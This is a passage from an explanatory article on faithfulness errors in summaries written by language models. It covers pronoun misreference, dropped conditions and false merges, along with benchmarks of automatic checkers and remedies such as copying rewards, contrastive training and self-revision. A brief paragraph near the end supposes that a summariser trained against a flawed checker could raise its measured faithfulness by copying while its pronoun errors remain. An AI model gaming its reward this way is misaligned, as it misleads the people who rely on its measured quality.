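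Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) try to avoid this in *TriQua* by attaching conditions, dates and other limits to a claim as separate qualifiers, so the program can mark the main claim correct and a qualifier wrong, or the reverse. They tested it on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, using Wikipedia as evidence and five open-weight language models, including Qwen3.5 and GLM-5, as checkers. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.89 to 0.91, a small gain over two earlier methods, which reached 0.86 to 0.90 and 0.88 to 0.89. The program can attach a condition as a qualifier only if the summary includes it. "Reyes will not face charges" leaves the condition out, so the checker still has to detect the omission from the source.

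### How the older checkers did on real errors

Pagnoni and colleagues used the FRANK labels to test nine automatic measures. They calculated the correlation between each measure's scores and the human judgements, where 1 is perfect correlation and 0 is none. They also corrected for the dataset and the system that wrote each summary. Without that correction, a measure could do well just by giving low scores to everything from a bad summariser, even if it scored that system's correct summaries no higher than its faulty ones.

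The table shows the results for CNN/DailyMail, where the summaries are long enough to contain errors between sentences.

| Measure | How it works | Correlation with human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Shared words | 0.12 |
| BERTScore (precision) | Similarity of words' internal representations | 0.35 |
| FEQA | Question answering | −0.01 |
| QAGS | Question answering | 0.13 |
| DAE | Dependency arcs | 0.25 |
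| FactCC | Sentence entailment | 0.36 |

Even FactCC's 0.36 is low. It corresponds to about 13% of the variation in the human judgements (0.36²).

To see which errors each measure detected, the researchers left out one group of errors at a time and recalculated the correlations. If a correlation fell, the measure had been picking up that group. For errors between sentences, which include coreference errors and wrong links between statements, the pattern differed sharply from the overall ranking:

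- Both question-answering measures had a negative association with these errors, so their correlations improved when the errors were left out. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that the measures had learned to ask mainly about named people and things.
- FactCC had almost no association with them, although its training data included sentences with swapped pronouns.
- DAE had the strongest association of all the measures.

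FactCC's result shows the limits of training on artificial errors. Changing "Her deputy" to "His deputy" alters a word, and a classifier can learn to notice this by comparing one sentence with the source. In a typical real error, the summary keeps the source's pronoun but puts a different sentence before it. FactCC also checks sentences separately, which may have contributed to the result.

DAE's success is harder to explain, since a copied pronoun keeps its grammatical links. The group also included wrong links between statements, but these were much rarer than coreference errors in the CNN/DailyMail summaries, so DAE must have detected some coreference errors. With an overall correlation of 0.25, it could still have missed many.

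### No best checker for every error

The systems in FRANK were already becoming outdated when later checkers appeared. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* combined nine labelled datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and compared nine checkers, four of them ChatGPT prompts, on summaries from older and newer systems. The study measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty summaries that a checker flags and the share of correct summaries that it accepts, so guessing scores 50%.

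On CNN/DailyMail, the checkers scored on average about 10 percentage points lower on summaries from the newest summarisers (fine-tuned models such as BART and T5) than on those from the oldest. QAFactEval, a question-answering checker, fell from 80.3% to 61.6%, and the entailment checker SummaC-Conv fell from 78.9% to 70.3%. Much of the apparent progress in checking had come from catching obvious mistakes that newer summarisers no longer made.

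No checker was best for every type of error, and the ranking also changed between datasets. For example, ChatGPT, given a yes-or-no prompt, caught 83% of the XSum summaries with intrinsic noun-phrase errors, which would include many false merges, but only 56% of those from CNN/DailyMail. SummaC-ZS, another entailment checker, caught 50% and 66% respectively.

These detection rates exclude false alarms. When prompted to reason step by step, ChatGPT caught 77% to 94% of faulty XSum summaries, depending on the error type, but its balanced accuracy on XSum was only 50% to 61%, so it must also have rejected a large share of the correct summaries. AggreFact also can't be used to determine which checker is best for pronouns, because it has no separate class for errors between sentences.

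### Language models as judges

Developers now often give a language model the source and the summary and ask it to find unsupported statements. The model can read both texts in full, so it has context that a one-sentence check lacks. The prompt can also name the errors to look for. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), GPT-4.1 checks financial summaries against a list of ten error types, which includes "Merging Claims" and "Omission of Qualifiers" but has no type for pronouns. The program treats a summary as faulty if either of two separate judgements is that it contains an error. This catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

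Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested how well four large models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, could find and describe individual errors. The best reached an F1 score of 0.67. A common mistake was to report details missing from the summary as errors, even when the prompt told the model to check only what the summary stated. A useful judge has to flag the omission of "unless new evidence emerges" but not of "on Monday", so a general instruction to report or ignore missing details would lead to the wrong result in one of these cases.

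Early language-model judges were especially poor at naming pronoun errors. In *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries*, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.60 for entity errors in the DiaSumFact dialogue summaries but only 0.10 for coreference errors. A small Llama 3 model trained on labelled errors reached 0.29 for coreference errors.

The answer format can also affect such scores. If a judge has to highlight the wrong words in "Anna Reyes was charged with fraud in March", it could mark the name or everything after it. Both answers are reasonable, but they share no words. In "Reyes will not face charges", the error is caused by missing words, which the judge can't highlight. Peisakhovsky and colleagues therefore ask the judge to describe each error in plain language, such as "the summary leaves out the condition", and have another language model compare these descriptions with human ones.

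### Naming an error and noticing it

Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, tested language models on FRANK's error categories, without the one for bad grammar. They started with summaries that the source supported and had language models insert errors, using nine methods. Two of these methods produced what they labelled coreference errors:

- Pronoun swapping changes a pronoun so that it no longer fits the person meant. To make the error less obvious, the program first replaces names with pronouns.
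- Sentence merging takes two related sentences and gives the actions or attributes from both to one subject. From the Reyes story, it could produce "Anna Reyes resigned on Monday and was charged with fraud in March."

The researchers also used the data to train two checkers, based on Llama and Qwen models with about 8 billion parameters. With each verdict, the checkers produce the relevant source sentences, an explanation and a correction. Only 64 of the 519 test examples contain a coreference error.

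| Checker | Coreference errors named correctly (artificial) | Balanced accuracy at flagging any error (artificial) | Balanced accuracy at flagging any error (FRANK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42% | – | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| o3 | 44% | 87% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9% | 89% | 77% |
| InFi-Checker-Llama | 95% | 94% | 77% |
| InFi-Checker-Qwen | 100% | 93% | 77% |

For the general models, the prompt contained no worked example in the naming test and one example in the flagging tests.

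The specialised checkers score far higher in the first column, but they had trained on 15,660 examples made by the same methods as the test errors. The test used different source documents, so they could not have memorised the answers, but they had learned to recognise and label this kind of error. When DeepSeek-V3.2 inserted the errors instead, using the same nine methods, the two checkers still named 89% and 91% of the coreference errors, so they were not relying only on quirks of the models that wrote their training data. This result is weak evidence of how well they detect errors made in other ways.

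The two specialised checkers lose almost all of their lead on FRANK, where real summarisers made the errors. Both had a balanced accuracy of 77.2%, compared with 77.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. They also correctly named far fewer of the coreference errors, 21% and 24%, though o3, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 named only 3% to 7%. All these naming rates may be somewhat low, because some FRANK summaries contain several types of error and the models tend to report just one.

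Naming an error's type is harder than detecting the error, and in this test the correct name also depends on a debatable convention. Bai and colleagues label merged sentences as coreference errors, but under FRANK's definitions a fact attached to the wrong person is usually an entity error. Given one worked example, DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled 10 of the 64 artificial coreference errors correctly, labelled 38 as entity errors and found no error in 11. o3 labelled 36 correctly, labelled 17 as entity errors and found no error in one. These two models therefore put most of the coreference errors they misnamed into one neighbouring category, although Bai and colleagues describe the general models' mistakes as scattered.

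GPT-4o's score for naming coreference errors also depended on the prompt, rising from 50% to 75% with one worked example but returning to 50% with three. For someone deciding whether to publish a summary, it matters little whether the judge labels "Anna Reyes was charged with fraud in March" an entity or a coreference error, as long as it flags the sentence. The label matters more to a developer deciding which fault to repair.

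The benchmark also includes errors that resemble omissions. One method turns a forecast into a fact by changing "The company forecast growth" to "The company grew". Another shortens "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue". But the results group these with other predicate and entity errors, so they don't show how well any model detects a lost qualifier.

### Errors that arose by themselves

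*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models detect naturally occurring errors in summaries. Llama 3.3 70B summarised 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and two trained annotators checked each summary for ten types of error. The researchers then asked four language models about each type separately, with examples in the prompt. The table shows the balanced accuracy of the two strongest models for five types.

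| Error | What the summary does | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker misattribution | Confuses the speakers | 71% | 73% |
| Wrong linking | Joins details that do not belong together | 69% | 54% |
| Viewpoint distortion | States as fact what a speaker only said | 78% | 57% |
| Wrong turn sequence | Changes the order of the conversation | 78% | 73% |
| Changed meaning | Alters a word or phrase in a way that changes the sense | 55% | 52% |

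Wrong linking is close to a false merge. In the researchers' example, a recipe with "roasted beets and potato salad" becomes one with roasted potato and beet salad. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did little better than guessing on such errors. Viewpoint distortion often involves dropping an attribution, and GPT-5 detected it much better than Claude did. Both models were near chance on changed meaning. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models accepted changes that the annotators counted as errors, so these low scores may partly reflect different standards.

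The speaker results may be worse for meetings, because these conversations had just two participants, labelled "Human" and "Assistant", which made "I" and "you" easy to assign. Most types of unsupported content appeared in about 15% to 30% of the summaries, or roughly 30 to 60 cases each, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

A judge with a balanced accuracy of 71% can flag more good summaries than faulty ones, which limits its practical use. If 20 of 100 summaries confuse the speakers, and the judge classifies 71% of both the faulty and the good summaries correctly, it would flag about 14 faulty summaries and 23 good ones. An editor would have to read all 37 to find the 14 errors, and the other six would go unflagged.

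When the researchers asked models only whether a summary contained any unsupported content, GPT-5 scored 66% with a basic definition and 67% with the full list of error types. The full list raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 65% to 68% but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's. These scores are far below the 87% to 90% that general models reached when flagging the artificial errors in InFi-Check. The texts and tasks also differ, and Belikova and Rykov caution against directly comparing scores on natural and artificial errors. But the specialised checkers' drop from 93% or more to 77% on FRANK also suggests that natural errors are harder to detect.

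GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 already have successors, which may be better judges. To show whether the newer models are better at detecting the errors covered here, a test would need naturally occurring errors and separate results for pronoun errors, lost conditions and false merges. A higher overall score could come entirely from catching more invented names and figures.

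## Have newer models and general remedies made these errors rare?

Language models make far fewer factual errors in summaries than the systems of 2017 to 2020 did, but their current error rate is harder to establish. Published rates for models from 2024 and 2025 range from 3% to 70%, depending on what researchers count and who does the counting. Far fewer studies count pronoun errors, lost conditions and false merges separately.

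### How often recent models are unfaithful

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of summary sentences that human annotators labelled unfaithful. Two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries and reviewed each other's work. Five language models then classified most of the same sentences, and the students rechecked any label that differed from a model's. They found 3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sentences unfaithful, 6% of GPT-5's and 32% of those by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. GPT-5 is newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a later release does not guarantee fewer errors.

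Even a low error rate per sentence can mean many faulty summaries. The summaries in this dataset averaged five sentences. If errors fall at random, about 27% of five-sentence summaries would contain at least one unfaithful sentence at a 6% error rate (1 − 0.94⁵), and about 14% would at a 3% rate.

The students put another 9% of all sentences in a separate category because checking them required outside knowledge. In one summary, for example, the golfer Jack Nicklaus wins the Masters Tournament six times, but the article mentions only the green jackets that its winners receive. A stricter study might count such sentences as unfaithful. The documents may also be harder than average, since they come from an earlier benchmark that focused on cases where automatic detectors disagreed.

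Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting unsupported content, runs a larger test that uses its own detector instead of human judges. In late 2025, it had models summarise more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. The detector flagged summaries of longer and more complex articles more often. The detector's accuracy limits the test. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by Vectara's researchers, reports that specialised detectors and language-model judges both still have limited accuracy in identifying unsupported content.

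Ramnath and colleagues found the highest rate, in dialogue summaries by Llama 3.3 70B. Their annotators counted even a harmless added explanation as an error.

| Source of the rate | Summariser | Who judged | Share judged faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Two researchers | 3% of sentences |
| Ding and colleagues | GPT-5 | Two researchers | 6% of sentences |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Two researchers | 32% of sentences |
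| Vectara | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (the best model) | A program | 3.3% of summaries |
| Vectara | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A program | Over 10% of summaries |
| Vectara | Gemini 3 Pro | A program | 13.6% of summaries |
| Ramnath and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Trained annotators | 70.3% of summaries |

All of these models have successors, so the rates describe the recent past.

Human annotators can also be too lenient. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examines summaries from four datasets that people had labelled faithful as a whole. In 2% to 40% of these summaries, depending on the dataset, all five language-model judges flagged at least one sentence. An annotator checked 78 of the flagged sentences against their sources and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful, with errors including swapped names, overstatements and wrong attributions. People who give one label to a whole summary apparently let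 a bad sentence pass when the rest is good, so they could easily miss a single misdirected pronoun. Labelling each sentence should help, although the same study found unsupported claims in some sentences that people had labelled faithful.

### Which errors remain

Ding and colleagues sort unfaithful sentences only into contradictions and fabrications, but some of their examples are familiar types of error:

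- An article says that the fighter José Aldo will defend his title for the eighth time, against Conor McGregor. The summary calls it McGregor's eighth defence.
- Golfers scored five holes-in-one in a day, which equalled a record from 2002. The summary has Camilo Villegas, who scored two of them, tying the record alone.
- Turkey insists that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace". The summary replaces "its" with "Syrian". The students labelled this sentence ambiguous, though Turkey is the more natural antecedent.
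- A chemical plant moved away from Xiamen after protests in 2007. The summary says that it "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007", which could also mean that the move took place that year. The article doesn't support that reading.

The dataset mixes new summaries with older ones, and the examples appear without model names. They show that language models still attach facts to the wrong person and misread pronouns, but they don't show how often the newest models do this.

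In the dialogue study, Llama 3.3 70B confused the speakers or changed the order of the conversation in 24% of its summaries, so speaker confusion alone affected at most roughly that share. In 20.8%, it stated as fact something that a speaker had only said, which often means it dropped an attribution. Confused speakers and wrongly linked details appeared mostly in the middle of a summary, and invented additions mostly at the end.

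*Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* has the largest count of errors by type. It used Llama 3 70B to sort the errors in 102,640 summaries from ten systems into FRANK's categories. By Llama's count, 28.7% of BART's sentences contained an error, compared with 6.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's. The paper reports 22.29% and 6.28%, apparently because it counts faulty sentences twice in the total. Most systems made mainly out-of-article and entity errors, and coreference errors were the rarest type.

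Because the same judge assessed all ten systems, this is reasonable evidence that language models make fewer errors overall. It is much weaker evidence that coreference errors are rare, since the judge may not recognise them. The researchers also trained a smaller model on these labels and tested it on summaries from FRANK, where people had found many coreference errors. The smaller model marked 769 sentences as faulty but labelled only one as a coreference error, and that label was wrong. The researchers attribute this to the rarity of such errors in its training data. But a language model had produced those labels, and in the InFi-Check tests, even strong general models rarely labelled FRANK's coreference errors correctly.

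Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, counted naturally occurring errors in summaries of software bug reports. They had Llama 3.2 summarise 80 reports under three headings: how to reproduce the fault, what happens and what should happen. Three of the researchers found missing information in 47.9% of the results and fabricated content in 12.3%. It is unclear whether these percentages refer to whole summaries, as the abstract says, or to their sections, as the main text suggests. "Missing information" also includes omissions that don't make a statement false. The researchers capped the output at 180 or 90 tokens, which may have cut some summaries short.

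For the rest of their study, Nirujan and colleagues planted errors in summaries and trained programs to find them. Such data can show how well a checker works, but not how often models make each error, because the researchers decide how common each one will be. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of summaries of long novels, combines planted errors with real ones from three language models. Its makers deliberately balanced eight error types and made half of the test summaries faulty, so the share of errors involving wrong names does not show how often a model gets names wrong when it summarises a novel. None of the eight types is specific to pronouns or lost conditions.

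### Is summarisation solved?

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, conclude that most conventional research on summarisation is no longer necessary, though they still see a need for better datasets and evaluation methods. They built new datasets for five summarisation tasks and asked people to compare summaries by language models, by older systems trained for each task and by human writers. The evaluators clearly preferred the language models' summaries, which were also more factually consistent and contained fewer additions from outside the source.

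Later work partly supports this position. Tianyi Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) paid freelance writers to summarise news articles because the existing reference summaries were a poor standard for comparison. Evaluators judged the language models' summaries to be about as good as the freelancers'. Current models should do at least as well on news.

Liu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, published in June 2026. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 on Chinese novels, scientific papers, sets of news articles, recorded talks and EU laws in 24 languages. For 1,820 sources, three crowd workers scored the five models' summaries and one human summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, without knowing who wrote each one. They also ranked the six by overall quality.

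The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than each model's on faithfulness and informativeness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human writers on coherence. The study does not count pronoun errors, omissions or false merges separately. A gap of 0.3 points could come from a few serious errors or many slight ones.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies favoured language models because they asked which summary people preferred, and people can prefer a fluent summary even if it is less faithful. This is probably at least partly right. In *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023), the co-authors themselves compared pairs of summaries by GPT-3.5 and smaller models, and their agreement averaged 0.044, which is close to none. When two summaries are similar in quality, an overall preference depends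 heavily on taste.

But the explanation cannot be complete, because the human summaries also won the overall rankings in the 2026 study, placing higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. Scoring faithfulness separately may have led the workers to give it more weight in their rankings. The source texts also differ, and a novel or a law leaves more room for error than a short news story, so language models could match people on news and still do worse on longer texts.

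The choice of annotators may also have contributed. Of 787 people who took the qualifying test, Liu and colleagues accepted the 167 whose scores resembled those of a single expert in each field. This excludes careless workers and raises agreement, but it also selects people who share that expert's standards.

Pu and colleagues counted additions from outside the source against a summary, whereas Liu and colleagues also checked claims against outside knowledge, which helps writers who add correct explanations. With Liu and colleagues' method, the human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than the models'.

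The models may have seen the published human summaries during training, so Liu and colleagues had 81 crowd workers write 120 new ones, with up to two hours for each and no AI tools. The human lead on faithfulness grew on all five datasets, from 0.29–0.38 points to 0.32–0.45. So people without specialist training, given enough time, still wrote more faithful summaries than some of the strongest models of early 2026.

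In the study's analysis of style, the models followed the order of the source more closely than the human writers did and shortened it less. This may make pronoun and clause-merging errors less common, because it should keep pronouns near their antecedents and reduce the need to join distant clauses. The models also used fewer modifiers per noun, so they may have dropped more qualifying words, but nobody has checked whether those words mattered.

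### Staying close to the source's wording

A summariser that copies more has fewer chances to change the meaning. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured this effect by making the same models copy more or less. During decoding, they multiplied the probability of a summary by a factor for every fragment copied from the source. For a fragment of *n* words, the factor is

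$$\lambda_h(n) = 2^{-n^2/h^2}$$

The setting *h* is the fragment length at which the factor equals one half, so a smaller *h* discourages copying more strongly. The researchers used the inverse, 1/λ, to encourage copying.

Because *n* is squared, one long fragment counts far more than several short ones. The table applies the study's strongest reward (*h* = 2) to sentences about Reyes and Hale, ignoring punctuation.

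| Summary sentence | Copied fragments | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Her deputy, Maria Hale, was charged with fraud in March." | 10 words | 2²⁵, about 34 million |
| "Anna Reyes was charged with fraud in March." | 2 and 6 words | 2¹⁰, or 1,024 |
| "She denies the charge." | 4 words | 2⁴, or 16 |
| "Hale denies the charge." | 1 and 3 words | 2²·⁵, about 5.7 |

The first two rows show why copying reduces false merges. A merge joins two fragments, and the reward is much higher for copying the source sentence without a join. However, the reward does not depend on whether a join is correct. "Her deputy was charged with fraud in March" correctly leaves out the name in the middle of the source sentence, but it receives the same reward as the false merge because its fragments have the same lengths.

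The remaining problem is unclear pronouns. The copied sentence in the first row begins with "Her", which has no antecedent if the summary doesn't mention Reyes. In the last two rows, the reward is almost three times higher for "She" than for "Hale", because replacing the pronoun with a name breaks up the copied fragment. A summariser that copies whole sentences is therefore less likely to say that the wrong woman was charged with fraud, but more likely to include pronouns that readers can't match to a person.

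Dreyer and colleagues trained BART models on several datasets, including CNN/DailyMail and Multi-News (whose summaries each cover several articles). They measured how much each summary reworded its source, from 0% to 100%, based on how many word sequences the two shared. Crowd workers then judged one sentence from each summary.

| Decoding rule | Rewording, CNN/DailyMail | Faithful sentences, CNN/DailyMail | Rewording, Multi-News | Faithful sentences, Multi-News |
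|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for copying | 9.7% | 94.8% | 26.8% | 82.2% |
| No rule | 17.6% | 91.2% | 37.0% | 73.5% |
| Mild penalty for copying | 43.5% | 87.0% | 56.1% | 68.5% |
| Strong penalty for copying | 70.8% | 76.7% | 76.2% | 53.5% |

Rewarding copying in BART reduced unfaithful sentences from 8.8% to 5.2% on CNN/DailyMail and from 26.5% to 17.8% on Multi-News. BART is an old model, so these rates are out of date, but the trade-off between rewording and faithfulness probably persists. It also makes rankings harder to interpret, because a model could do well on Vectara's test by rewording articles more accurately or just by copying more of them.

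These results count all types of error together, and the method was poorly suited to finding pronoun errors. The researchers sampled sentences with probability proportional to their length, so workers judged relatively few short sentences such as "She denies the charge." Workers judged whether each sentence agreed with the article, and a sentence with a dangling pronoun can pass that test.

FRANK's figures for CNN/DailyMail fit the expected pattern better. The pointer-generator, which copied heavily, made about a third as many entity errors as the plain sequence-to-sequence model, but almost as many coreference errors. The two systems differ in other ways, so this is only indirect evidence.

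Copying can make a text longer, less readable and less well adapted to its audience. Dreyer and colleagues therefore proposed a score that combines faithfulness and rewording, with twice as much weight on faithfulness. On CNN/DailyMail, the summaries written under the strong penalty for copying score highest, at 74.7, although almost a quarter of their sentences are unfaithful. The ordinary summaries score 66.7. That weighting may suit a comparison of research systems, but a news editor would be unlikely to accept it.

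### Training against unfaithful summaries

Ordinary training raises the probability of the reference summary without singling out the errors that would do the most harm. Contrastive training adds pairs of faithful and corrupted summaries and teaches the model to prefer the faithful one. In a simple version, the extra penalty is

$$\max\left(0,\; m - \log P(Y^{+} \mid X) + \log P(Y^{-} \mid X)\right)$$

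Here *Y*⁺ is the faithful summary, *Y*⁻ the corrupted one and *m* a safety margin. The penalty disappears once the faithful summary is sufficiently more probable than the corrupted one.

Kulikov and colleagues' penalty against early stopping has the same form, with a cut-off text in place of *Y*⁻. In German–English translation, it reduced the share of cut-off texts that scored higher than the full text from 34% to 3%. This is evidence that contrastive training can correct one specific preference. Kulikov and colleagues tested only translation, so their results are not evidence that summaries lose fewer conditions.

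The choice of corrupted summaries determines what the model can learn. *LongNovel* mentions early methods that swapped names or inserted negations, and Cao and Wang (2021), who instead used system outputs with low likelihood scores. In the Reyes story, a program can easily create a false merge by replacing "Maria Hale" with "Anna Reyes". To create a misleading omission, it has to delete "unless new evidence emerges" rather than a phrase that is harmless to omit, such as "on Monday". To create a pronoun misreference, it has to remove or move a neighbouring sentence. A training set made mostly of name swaps would therefore cover false merges better than the other two errors.

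Even suitable artificial errors may differ from those that summarisers make. Zhu and colleagues' classifier recognised artificial coreference errors almost perfectly but did poorly on real ones. A summariser trained on similar data could learn to avoid the artificial errors and still make its own. The method also takes extra computing time because the model has to process at least two summaries for each source.

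Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch by training the model on its own summaries. The model generates several, a checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Ramnath and colleagues cite two recent systems, by Song and colleagues (2025) and Oh and colleagues (2025), that use a language model's detailed feedback in this training.

Its success depends on the checker's accuracy, and as errors become rarer, a larger share of the sentences the checker penalises are faithful. On the sentences that Ding and colleagues labelled, GPT-5 caught 71% of the unfaithful ones and wrongly flagged about 6% of the faithful ones. If a summariser wrote 1,000 sentences, 60 of them unfaithful, a checker with these rates would penalise about 43 of the unfaithful sentences and about 56 of the faithful ones. MiniCheck 7B, a much cheaper checker, caught only 26% of the unfaithful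 sentences.

Random false alarms would partly cancel out over many examples. But if the checker tends to reject good paraphrases, the summariser can raise its score by copying, and if the checker also misses dangling pronouns, the reward does not penalise copying those. Measured faithfulness would then rise while the pronoun errors remained or even increased.

It is also hard to show that either kind of training reduces a particular error. When Wu and colleagues evaluated their training method, annotators recorded almost no coreference errors even in the original model's summaries, so the evaluation could not have revealed an improvement in pronouns.

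### Checking a draft and revising it

Check-and-revise methods need no training. Liu and colleagues had each of their five models draft a summary, then asked it to check the draft against the source, correct inaccuracies and unjustified statements, and add missing key claims. Crowd workers compared the revised summaries with human ones for 120 sources. The table shows how often they preferred the human summary on each quality, so lower numbers are better for the models.

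| Method | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence request | 74% | 75% | 50% | 53% |
| Detailed request | 68% | 71% | 42% | 49% |
| Detailed request, listing key claims first | 65% | 66% | 42% | 54% |
| Detailed request, then self-correction | 64% | 69% | 44% | 56% |

Self-correction improved the models' faithfulness results against the human summaries by four percentage points, but with only 120 sources, that could be chance. The human summaries still won almost two thirds of the comparisons. A more detailed prompt, which for most datasets included an instruction not to add outside information, seems to have helped slightly more than self-correction and took almost no extra effort. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made almost no difference.

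The second pass roughly doubles the computation, because the model must reread the source and write another summary. The revised summaries also did worse on conciseness. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models removed low-confidence claims and sometimes lost coverage as a result. However, the lead of human-written summaries on informativeness shrank slightly, so any such loss was too small to show up in the average.

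These comparisons do not show whether self-correction repaired any pronouns, conditions or false merges. In principle it could repair all three, because the model can compare the draft with the source. But if the model linked "she" to the wrong person when writing the draft, it may do so again when checking. A different model might catch the error, but it would also flag some correct sentences, which might then be changed.

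How a model revises its draft also matters, because removing one error can introduce another. Suppose a draft reads "Anna Reyes resigned on Monday. Her deputy, Maria Hale, was charged with fraud in April. She denies the charge." The charge actually came in March. Correcting the month makes the summary faithful, but if the model deletes the whole second sentence, "she" appears to refer to Reyes and the summary falsely implies that Reyes was charged.
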